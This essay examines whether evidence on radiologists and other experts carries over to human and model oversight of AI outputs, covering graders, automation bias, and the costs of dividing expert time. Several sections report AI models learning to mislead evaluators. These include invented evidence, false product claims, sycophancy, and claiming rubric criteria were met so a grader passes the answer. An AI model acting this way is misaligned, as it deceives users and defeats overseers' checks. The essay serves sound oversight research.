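
The trial's interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report. Excluding meetings about disputed cases, that means an average of 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, so only about one woman in eight had two readers.

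The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues counted until the next screening round or for two years after the last one. The trial was designed to test whether this rate was meaningfully worse with AI, and it showed that it was not. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. With numbers this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 18%.

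Sensitivity rose significantly, but the rise is hard to interpret. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. If radiologists had found only those 11 extra cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 77%. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped the women. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these two groups.

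Some of the earlier detection seems to have been useful. The AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, according to the summary by the Institut National du Cancer (2026). Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity also rose from 60% to 71.1% in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram.

### Why sorting worked although readers follow the AI

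Experienced readers in the automation bias experiments missed many cancers that the AI had left unmarked. The Swedish radiologists may well have done the same, but they could still have found more cancers overall than they would have without AI. Suppose the AI rates 90% of cancers as high-risk, and readers find 85% of those but only 40% of the cancers it rates as low-risk. Without AI, they find 73.8% of each kind. Using AI would then raise the share of all cancers they find from 73.8% to 80.5%.

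| AI's rating | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 900 | 664 | 765 |
| Low risk | 100 | 74 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

These invented figures match the trial's sensitivity with and without AI, even though readers using AI miss almost half of the cancers they would otherwise have found among those the AI missed. The total loss is small because readers in screening, unlike those in the experiments, seldom see a case that the AI gets wrong.

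Sorting may also have limited the harm. The trial's AI never cleared a woman by itself, so even a low-risk mammogram had one human reader who could notice a cancer. It also assigned second readers to the group where cancers were concentrated. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI puts 7 of them in a high-risk group of 125, then 5.6% of that group has cancer, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else. Readers who expect to find something are less prone to the prevalence effect. But the trial tested sorting and detection support together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

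### Leaving some cases to the AI alone

Sorting saves more work if nobody reads the cases the AI considers safe. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 archived screening examinations. Its researchers propose that radiologists read only the examinations the AI rates as high-risk. This would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Replacing two readers with one can save at most half the work, so saving 70% requires leaving many women's examinations without a human reader.

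The 2.7% is also measured against what the original radiologists found, so it doesn't count cancers the AI might have found in women they had cleared. It doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they no longer read most of the normal images. A trial like MASAI would be needed to test that.

Google DeepMind tried a similar division of labour on text. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was factually accurate. An AI with a search engine judged every sentence 50 times. Its most common answer counted as its verdict, and the share of attempts giving that answer counted as its confidence. People recruited online, who were not expert fact-checkers, judged the same sentences.

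| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of people, unaided | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280 sentences, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The people were worse than the AI overall but improved the result, because the AI's accuracy fell much further than theirs on sentences where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues call this hybridization. They picked the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on the study's sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

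Sorting by confidence misses errors that the AI makes with high confidence. The percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked. More than half of its errors were therefore in sentences that no person would have checked. A developer who relies on this method still needs people to check a random sample of the confident cases.

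### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show the people who judge the doubtful sentences. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work, from a list of search results to its full reasoning with a verdict and a confidence score. The table gives the average accuracy of individuals on the 280 doubtful sentences.

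| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |

The full version helped most when the AI was right, but it had no detectable effect on overall accuracy. The gain of 15 points on the 60% of cases where the AI was right must therefore have been offset by a loss of about 20 points on the rest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that a persuasive explanation might lead people to defer to the assistant every time.

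Only the version with search results and quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy. People still had to reach their own conclusion, and the evidence could help even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. They were not misled when the AI was wrong, but they did no better than unaided people when it was right.

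When a majority vote of people with this evidence decided the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people were unaided. Practice may explain part of that gain, because the unaided judgements came from the first round of the study, while people from earlier rounds could join the later one. In a still later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and hybridization without assistance reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

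This last result matters for experts because they already have the skill that these people gained through practice. Assistance that helps beginners may only distract experts. An assistant that once passed a test may also stop helping as its users' skills change, so organisations should repeat the comparison with unaided evaluators when that happens.

### When checking strengthens a wrong belief

The AI's answer cannot be hidden from an evaluator whose task is to judge it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 106 freelancers who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw the answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model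 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, so after their research they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer from the model. For the cases where the model was wrong, specialists later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

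The participants' confidence in the model's answer also rose after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which justifies slightly more confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would contradict a fifth of wrong answers and no right ones. If the research finds no contradiction, the chance rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%.

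Searches that expose an error should sharply lower confidence in the answer. If someone weighs evidence correctly, research can raise their confidence in a particular wrong answer, but it should lower their average confidence across all wrong answers (measured in log odds, as Recchia and colleagues did). The participants' average confidence rose instead. They seem to have counted every fact that agreed with some part of the model's answer as support for its conclusion, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Specialists who know where an argument is likely to fail might do better, and Recchia and colleagues say their finding may not apply to them.

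They also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. In the part that tested factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one, and people who sent none did best. This weakens the experiment as evidence that people can oversee a model by questioning it.

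Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This can produce impressive results without anyone detecting an error. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the others, the pair is right on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%, which is more than either would get alone. On questions where the person knows nothing, the pair is exactly as accurate as the model and catches none of its mistakes.

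The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because people also ask more about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in the other part of the experiment, which used stories too long for participants to read in the time allowed. But the simple strategy is enough to explain the gain on factual questions, so a test of oversight needs to rule it out. Recchia and colleagues propose comparing any method with a baseline in which people see only the model's answer. They know of no published method that has outperformed this baseline with human judges and a leading model.

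### Scoring alone against a rubric

A model can grade answers without a human judging each case. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, physicians wrote the criteria, and the company's GPT-4.1 model decides whether an answer meets each one. OpenAI checked this grader by comparing its marks with physicians' marks, using a measure called macro F1.

F1 combines two shares. For the mark "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" marks that physicians also gave, and sensitivity is the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader reproduced:

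F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which prevents a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common mark. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always chose "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for that mark, 0 for the other, and a macro F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians in 55% to 75% of cases, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another.

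This makes the grader a reasonable substitute for one more physician for predicting what a physician would mark, but it doesn't show that the marks are right. Suppose a physician is right on 85% of yes-or-no marks and a grader agrees with her on 75%. The grader is right on 90% if it never repeats her mistakes, but on only 60% if it repeats all of them. Telling these two graders apart requires cases where someone has established the answer in another way.

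AI judges can match experts more closely if the experts first agree on what they are looking for. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, does this. Its staff interview senior experts about actual AI answers and turn the experts' reasoning into written standards. Other experts label a set of answers by those standards, and the developers adjust the AI judge until it agrees with the labels about as well as the experts agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

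The first application was to AI answers about the news. Two experts judged the answers' neutrality by the written standards, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, and the AI judge's F1 score against their consensus was 0.86. On source quality, the experts' alphas were 0.83 and 0.69, and the judge's F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.97. Leading models without this preparation did much worse on every measure of source quality.

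The comparison suggests that a grader needs to know the experts' standards in detail. But F1, unlike alpha, doesn't correct for chance, so the two scores can't be compared directly. For example, if 94% of sources deserve the same label, a judge that always gives that label has an ordinary F1 of 0.97 for it. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. When experts still disagree on principle after discussion, Forum AI decides the label by majority vote, so the judge learns to apply one side's view consistently.

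An online exchange about the DeepMind work raised the question of whether experts would still be needed if a grader could predict their judgments perfectly. A critic argued that an AI able to predict a committee's decisions makes the committee unnecessary. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and check again as values change. Their reply seems right for any grader in use today, but such checks take far fewer expert hours than grading everything.

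### Judging research without a precise rubric

Model graders do much worse at judging which piece of research is more worthwhile. *TASTE*, a test published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, asked models to choose the better proposal in each of a set of pairs, all AI-written and all for AI safety research. The right answer was the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals matched those of researchers outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements about which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They estimate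 that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals that remained.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%. None of them, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was clearly different from chance, which produces scores between roughly 40% and 60% on this many pairs.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are also persistently optimistic when they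 judge whether the methods in machine-learning proposals are sound.

The human score of 77% applies to pairs that the researchers found easy to separate. It also measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which the published schedule confirms, and that the models used little computation and no web search. More time might change the experts' preferences, and a model that disagrees with a hasty preference isn't necessarily wrong. But a developer who replaced these researchers with a model would get noticeably different choices of projects.

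AI did better when scientists judged its criticisms on their merits. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

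On a measure that combined the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. Most of their mistakes came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of long documents, and exaggerating minor problems.

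The comparison somewhat favoured the AI. The researchers told it to make at most five criticisms and to support them with quotations, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average and followed no set format. A reviewer who lists every small correction will score lower per criticism without being less useful to the authors. The result is still good evidence that AI can point out flaws for an expert to check.

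Kim and colleagues had a good reason not to test whether AI reached the same verdicts as human reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A model could find real errors even if its verdicts matched the reviewers' no better than chance.

### Errors shared by the grader and the graded model

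A model grader may overlook the same faults that the graded model makes, since both learned from much the same text. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are faulty and the grader misses a fifth of the faults at random. Then 2% of all outputs are faulty ones that the grader missed. If the grader can't recognise half of the faults and misses a fifth of the rest, that share rises to 6%.

Training makes this worse if developers reward the model for passing the grader, because the model learns to avoid the faults the grader catches but not the rest. In the example, training could remove all the faulty outputs except the 5% that the grader can't recognise, and the grader would then report no faults.

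Model graders can also favor answers for reasons unrelated to quality. *DesignTaste* (2026) cites earlier work that tested whether graders favor answers shown in a certain position, longer answers, or their own writing. Developers can cancel the effect of position by grading in both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, but this doesn't help with faults the grader can't see.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using several AI graders from different companies, a common suggestion, helps less than one would hope. Their AI reviewers ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet 21% of the criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of perspectives.

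However, two reviewers can make the same criticism without sharing any errors, for example when both find a paper's most serious flaw. The AI reviewers also had the same instructions and could raise only a few points each, which would push them towards the same ones, while journals often choose human reviewers for their different expertise. The finding is a reason to suspect shared blind spots, but measuring them requires faults that the AI reviewers missed and someone else found.

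People are a better safeguard if their mistakes differ from the AI's. In the DeepMind experiment, the sentences the AI judged least reliably were only moderately harder for people, which is why hybridization worked. Developers can also give the grader information that the graded model lacked, for example by letting it run the code it is grading or search for sources. The most direct protection is to have experts check a random sample of the work the grader passed, so that the count of faults at least includes those the grader can't recognise.

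### Losing the skill to work unaided

These safeguards need experts who can still judge a case without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised the worry that regular use of AI weakens this ability. The study compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths.

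Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying than if beginners had failed to learn.

But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried and the patients may have had fewer adenomas. Examinations with AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Since trials usually find that such software raises detection, the lower rate suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. It could also mean that the AI only partly made up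 for a loss of skill.

In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, people's unaided accuracy rose over the rounds, even though many had worked with AI help in between. But they were beginners who still had much to learn, and the less able may have dropped out.

A better study would randomly assign experienced evaluators to work with or without AI for months, then test both groups unaided on the same cases. Until someone runs such a study, an organisation can protect itself with fairly little effort by having its evaluators judge a share of their ordinary cases without AI. This keeps them in practice and produces the unaided judgements needed to measure whether the AI helps. If their unaided accuracy on cases with known answers starts to fall, the organisation can increase that share before it has to rely on skills they have lost.

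## Does the evidence from image reading carry over to AI oversight?

Keeping experts in practice is worthwhile only if practised experts can judge AI outputs well. Most measurements of expert judgement come from medicine, and applying them to AI depends on an argument by analogy:

1. Judging AI output is skilled judgement under uncertainty, as image reading is.
2. Trained and audited image readers still disagree, tire and defer to machines.
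3. People who judge AI outputs have no better training and face no stricter audits.
4. Oversight that depends on a few experts will therefore show the same faults.

### The argument and its weak points

Premise 1 is false for outputs that a machine can check. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, and a computer can verify a formal proof. Where people have to judge, approving an output requires searching it until they are confident that no flaw remains, much as clearing a mammogram does. That search is hard even with good tools, although confirming a flaw is usually easier than producing flawless work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students with programming experience judge AI-written programs. The students could run the programs on their own tests, but they were still wrong about 31% of the time. In *Scaling Reinforcement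 Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike reported that people judged programs slightly better with help from a model trained to point out bugs, but the difference could have been chance. The premise therefore holds for whatever mechanical checks don't cover.

Premise 2 looks overstated. Many of the worst results come from laboratory tests with deliberately difficult cases. In routine screening in England, readers' cancer detection did not detectably fall over a batch, and the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied gave AI advice too little weight on average. The evidence still supports a narrower premise, that readers disagree in routine screening as well as in the laboratory, that hospital records show more errors at night, and that readers often give machine advice too much or too little weight. The premise should not include the collapse of attention within half an hour seen in radar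 operators.

English screening readers have minimum caseloads, yearly tests and biopsy results to learn from. No comparable public scheme seems to exist for people who grade AI. Some of these graders are physicians who check health answers, and mathematicians may spend weeks on one proof, while a screening reader takes about a minute per woman. These are reasons to doubt premise 3, but knowing a subject doesn't give someone practice, with feedback, at judging other people's work in it.

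Much of the feedback that developers use comes from people with far less preparation. According to Wen and colleagues, it often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on each judgement. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, says that some reward models score answers more on length and agreement with the user than on factual accuracy, partly because of gaps in annotators' knowledge. It proposes estimating how far each annotator's judgement reflects what that person values, and giving doubtful judgements less weight in training. Developers may train and audit their in-house graders better than their publications show, so the premise that graders are poorly prepared is well supported for the public but uncertain for hired specialists.

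Even if all three premises hold, similar jobs can produce different mistakes. But there is direct evidence of two of the faults in AI oversight. Physicians often disagreed about the HealthBench answers, and the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment became more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them. There is still little direct evidence of fatigue among AI graders. The argument is a reasonable guide to which kinds of fault to look for, but we can't use it to predict how large they will be, because that depends on several ways in which overseeing a model differs from reading a scan.

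### Models learn what their graders approve

In one respect, the medical evidence makes overseeing AI look easier than it is. A model in training changes in response to its graders and can learn to produce the kind of mistake they overlook, whereas tumours don't come to look more like healthy tissue because radiologists missed earlier ones.

Flattery was an early sign of the problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research showing that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering.

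Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could also make wrong answers more convincing. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators with reading or teaching experience had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, students had ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, using three rewards.

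| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, reward based on careful ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Text questions, reward based on public votes between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

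Training the model raised evaluators' approval of its outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more correct. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than a coin toss after the training. They still used the full three minutes on text questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazy. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

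The effect on how a developer judges the model can be large. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong and evaluators approve 90% of the right ones. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, 16% of approved answers are wrong. If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, 24% of approved answers are wrong, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

The exact figures are dated, because these models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were skilled readers and students rather than leading specialists. The cause, a reward that shared the evaluators' weaknesses, is more likely to last. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for real correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

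A newer experiment used stronger pressure. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for making an AI juror more certain of guilt. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. When the juror began doubtful, the number of claims the models invented rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 steps of training.

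Scepticism made the problem worse. After training, one of the models invented evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a doubtful one. Screening readers find more cancers when they lower their threshold for flagging an image, but a suspicious grader can push a model in training to fabricate evidence if that is the easiest way to persuade the grader.

The later invented claims were also cruder. A model that checked each claim against the evidence recognised them as invented more easily than the early ones. Graders who check claims individually may therefore catch inventions that graders who form an overall impression miss. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct.

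People may be harder to persuade than an AI juror. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how far models changed human participants' attitudes. Training on persuasive material increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, but a further stage of preference training made almost no measured difference (−0.01). The second comparison involved only about 320 people, so it could have missed an effect of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The study also measured changes in attitude, whereas the risk in oversight is that people accept false answers. The result is a reason to doubt that every kind of preference training makes models more persuasive, but it doesn't refute what Wen and colleagues found.

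Asking a model to reconsider its answer is a weak safeguard. A shadow on a scan stays the same when a radiologist looks again, but a model may abandon a correct answer because a person questioned it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards agreement. That explanation fits the study's results, but the study couldn't test it by looking inside the models. If a model changes its answer whether or not it was right, the evaluator learns little from the change.

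### Many AI errors never come to light

Screening readers learn of some of their misses from interval cancers, but an evaluator who approves a subtly wrong legal memo has no similar way to find out. For errors of this kind, the medical evidence again gives too optimistic a picture of oversight, because the experts studied had learned from outcomes and the researchers could measure how often those experts were wrong.

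In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether a judge sees the outcome. They trained a shopping assistant that could see which features three products had, while the customer, played by another AI, could not. In one version, the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the other, the customer first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.

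When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customer's real benefit fell below zero. On the researchers' scale, buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the needed feature scored −1, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When the ratings were given after the outcome, the real benefit rose and became positive. A smaller study with human users had results in the same direction.

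*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that models became more indifferent to the truth after such training. However, it tested models that Liang and colleagues had trained, so it is not independent confirmation.

The remedy in this experiment was easy to apply because a table listed what every product could do. For most expert advice, someone would have to guess the outcome, and a confident wrong guess could also mislead the grader. But some AI errors become apparent much sooner than a cancer does, such as when a program crashes within seconds. In those cases, developers can learn about their evaluators faster than any screening programme could, and the medical evidence is too pessimistic a guide.

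### Long answers have more places for a fault

A screening reader only has to decide whether to recall a woman, while an evaluator may have to judge a 40-page report. The fault could be a false claim, a missing one or a bad assumption that the rest of the report depends on.

Suppose a report makes 50 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the evaluator catches 90% of the wrong ones. About 39% of reports will contain an error before she checks them, and about 5% still will afterwards, even though only one in 1,000 individual claims will be wrong and uncaught. A catch rate that would be excellent in screening therefore leaves errors in many long outputs, even before accounting for fatigue.

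Unlike a mammogram, open-ended text can also include the model's comments on its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded in training for satisfying an AI grader's list of criteria. As training went on, the model increasingly stated that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the grader could still give them high scores. The researchers regraded such answers with an instruction to ignore these statements and quote the passage that satisfied each criterion.

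The same method would help human evaluators by turning one large judgement into several small ones. A long answer can also include its reasoning and sources, which gives an evaluator more to check than a scan gives a radiologist. But somebody has to write the list of criteria, and noticing that an important criterion is missing may take more expertise than applying the list. The medical evidence overstates how well people would judge long outputs as a whole, but it is a more accurate guide to how well they would judge short, separate claims.

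### One model repeats its mistakes

A fault in a widely used model can recur in every conversation that triggers it, whereas a radiologist's habit of overlooking a certain kind of tumour affects only the women whose scans she reads. Medical error rates therefore understate the damage that a single blind spot in a model can do.

Detection rates from image reading understate the chance of discovering a fault that recurs across an AI's outputs. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs contain the same fault, and evaluators notice it only 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that they overlook all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. One correct flag can then lead the developer to search for the other nine and fix the model, whereas finding a cancer in one woman doesn't help another woman whose cancer the readers missed.

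This advantage depends on someone treating even a single flag as a possible sign of a fault in the model. If a majority vote overrules the one evaluator who noticed the fault, or the developer corrects only that output, the fault stays in the model. Checking ten times as many outputs also won't help if evaluators can never recognise the fault.

### When the AI is better than its judge

In most of the image-reading studies, the AI and the experts were close enough in skill for each to catch some of the other's errors, but that may not last. The clearest example is in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announced a study that *Science* published on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal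 of Medicine. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The AI system or physician started with a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered medical tests. A separate AI held the case file and released only the information they requested. If the file lacked a requested result, this AI made up one consistent with the case. MAI-DxO had a single language model play five doctors, one of whom looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

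A third AI graded the final diagnosis against the published one, using a five-point scale that physicians had written. Physicians checked its grading of 112 diagnoses and disagreed on only five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly. Grading a diagnosis is much easier than making one when there is a trusted answer to compare it against. Establishing that the AI was ahead would have been far harder without the published diagnoses.

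The physicians worked without the specialists they could consult in a hospital, and the study couldn't show whether patients would have done better. Still, the lead is too large for these conditions alone to explain. The study used simulated cases, but epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that o1, an older OpenAI model, also outperformed physicians in a separate study that included real emergency cases.

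Suppose that whether the physician is right on a case is independent of whether the AI is. On the very hard cases, only the AI would be right in 53% and only the physician in 6%. A physician who corrected the AI in every case that she alone got right would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. But if she also overruled it in a tenth of the cases that it alone got right, she would lose more than 5 of those 6 points. The same cases are probably hard for both, so she could gain even less.

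A physician might still recognise a correct diagnosis that she would not have reached herself, or notice that one finding doesn't fit. The study didn't test physicians in that role, so it shows only that solving the case again is a poor way for them to supervise a system this much better than they are.

In an experiment that Leike described, researchers trained large models on labels produced by smaller models, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The large models clearly outperformed the small ones on common language tasks, but barely did so at predicting which answer people would prefer. Small models differ from people, as Leike acknowledged, but the result suggests that a weak judge can also limit a strong model's performance, as well as fail to catch its errors.

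When an AI is much better than the expert checking it, the medical evidence overstates what the expert can catch unaided. It also overstates the harm of automation bias, because following a much better adviser is usually right. But an expert who always follows the AI adds no protection against its mistakes.

### Which findings carry over

The arithmetic of agreement, voting and answer keys applies directly to AI oversight, because it is the same whatever the experts are judging. The study designs also carry over, such as comparing evaluators with and without an assistant, or examining a random sample of the outputs they approved.

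Findings about people's habits carry over to AI oversight in direction but not in size. Evaluators will probably want stronger evidence before reporting a fault when faults are rare, make more mistakes on night shifts and overlook some of what an assistant fails to mention. Wrong advice will probably mislead beginners most. Discussion should settle disagreements when one person has seen something the others can confirm, but it should help less with disagreements over principle. The sizes of these effects depend on the cases and the people, so a developer shouldn't use catch rates from mammogram experiments to plan oversight of a coding model.

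Results that depend on how screening works don't carry over to AI oversight. The Swedish trial's reduction in reading time depended on a particular AI, a stable population and a disease with known prevalence. Radiologists can read 200 mammograms in a row without a detectable loss of sensitivity, but that is no reason to expect the same of someone reading 200 research reports.

A developer also cannot assume that an evaluator's catch rate stays valid. A screening programme can rely on last year's figures because cancers look much the same from one year to the next. But after a developer trains a model on its evaluators' verdicts, the remaining faults are more likely to be ones those evaluators miss, so the developer has to measure the catch rate again on the new model's mistakes.

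## Dividing scarce expert time among the three responses

Measuring evaluators takes expert hours that could have gone into judging outputs. Panels and gold standards take those hours too, and an AI grader needs experts to check it. The calculations below apply the same budget of expert hours to all three responses, because the best way to divide it depends on what a developer wants to find out.

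Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs and the developer can get at most 1,200 expert grades, each a pass or a fail. Each grade has an 85% chance of being correct, whether the output is good or faulty. The developer wants to estimate the share of outputs that are good, which is actually 80%.

### One grade each, or several

If 1,200 randomly chosen outputs get one grade each, the experts pass 85% of the good ones and 15% of the faulty ones:

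0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

The expected result is 71%, nine points too low. The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out because good outputs, which can be failed by mistake, outnumber faulty ones, which can be passed by mistake, four to one.

The result also has sampling error, since another 1,200 outputs would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result from its expected value, is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,200), or 1.3 points. The grading error is about seven times as large. Collecting ten times as many grades would cut the standard error to 0.4 points but would not reduce the grading error, so the developer would become more confident in a wrong figure.

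The alternative is to have three such experts grade each output and use the majority grade. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 93.9% of the time, but 1,200 grades then cover only 400 outputs. The last column combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Use of the 1,200 grades | Outputs graded | Expected pass rate | Standard error, in points | Typical total error, in points |
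|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade each | 1,200 | 71.0% | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Two grades, and a third if they differ | 532 | 76.4% | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Three grades, majority | 400 | 76.4% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Five grades, majority | 240 | 78.4% | 2.7 | 3.1 |

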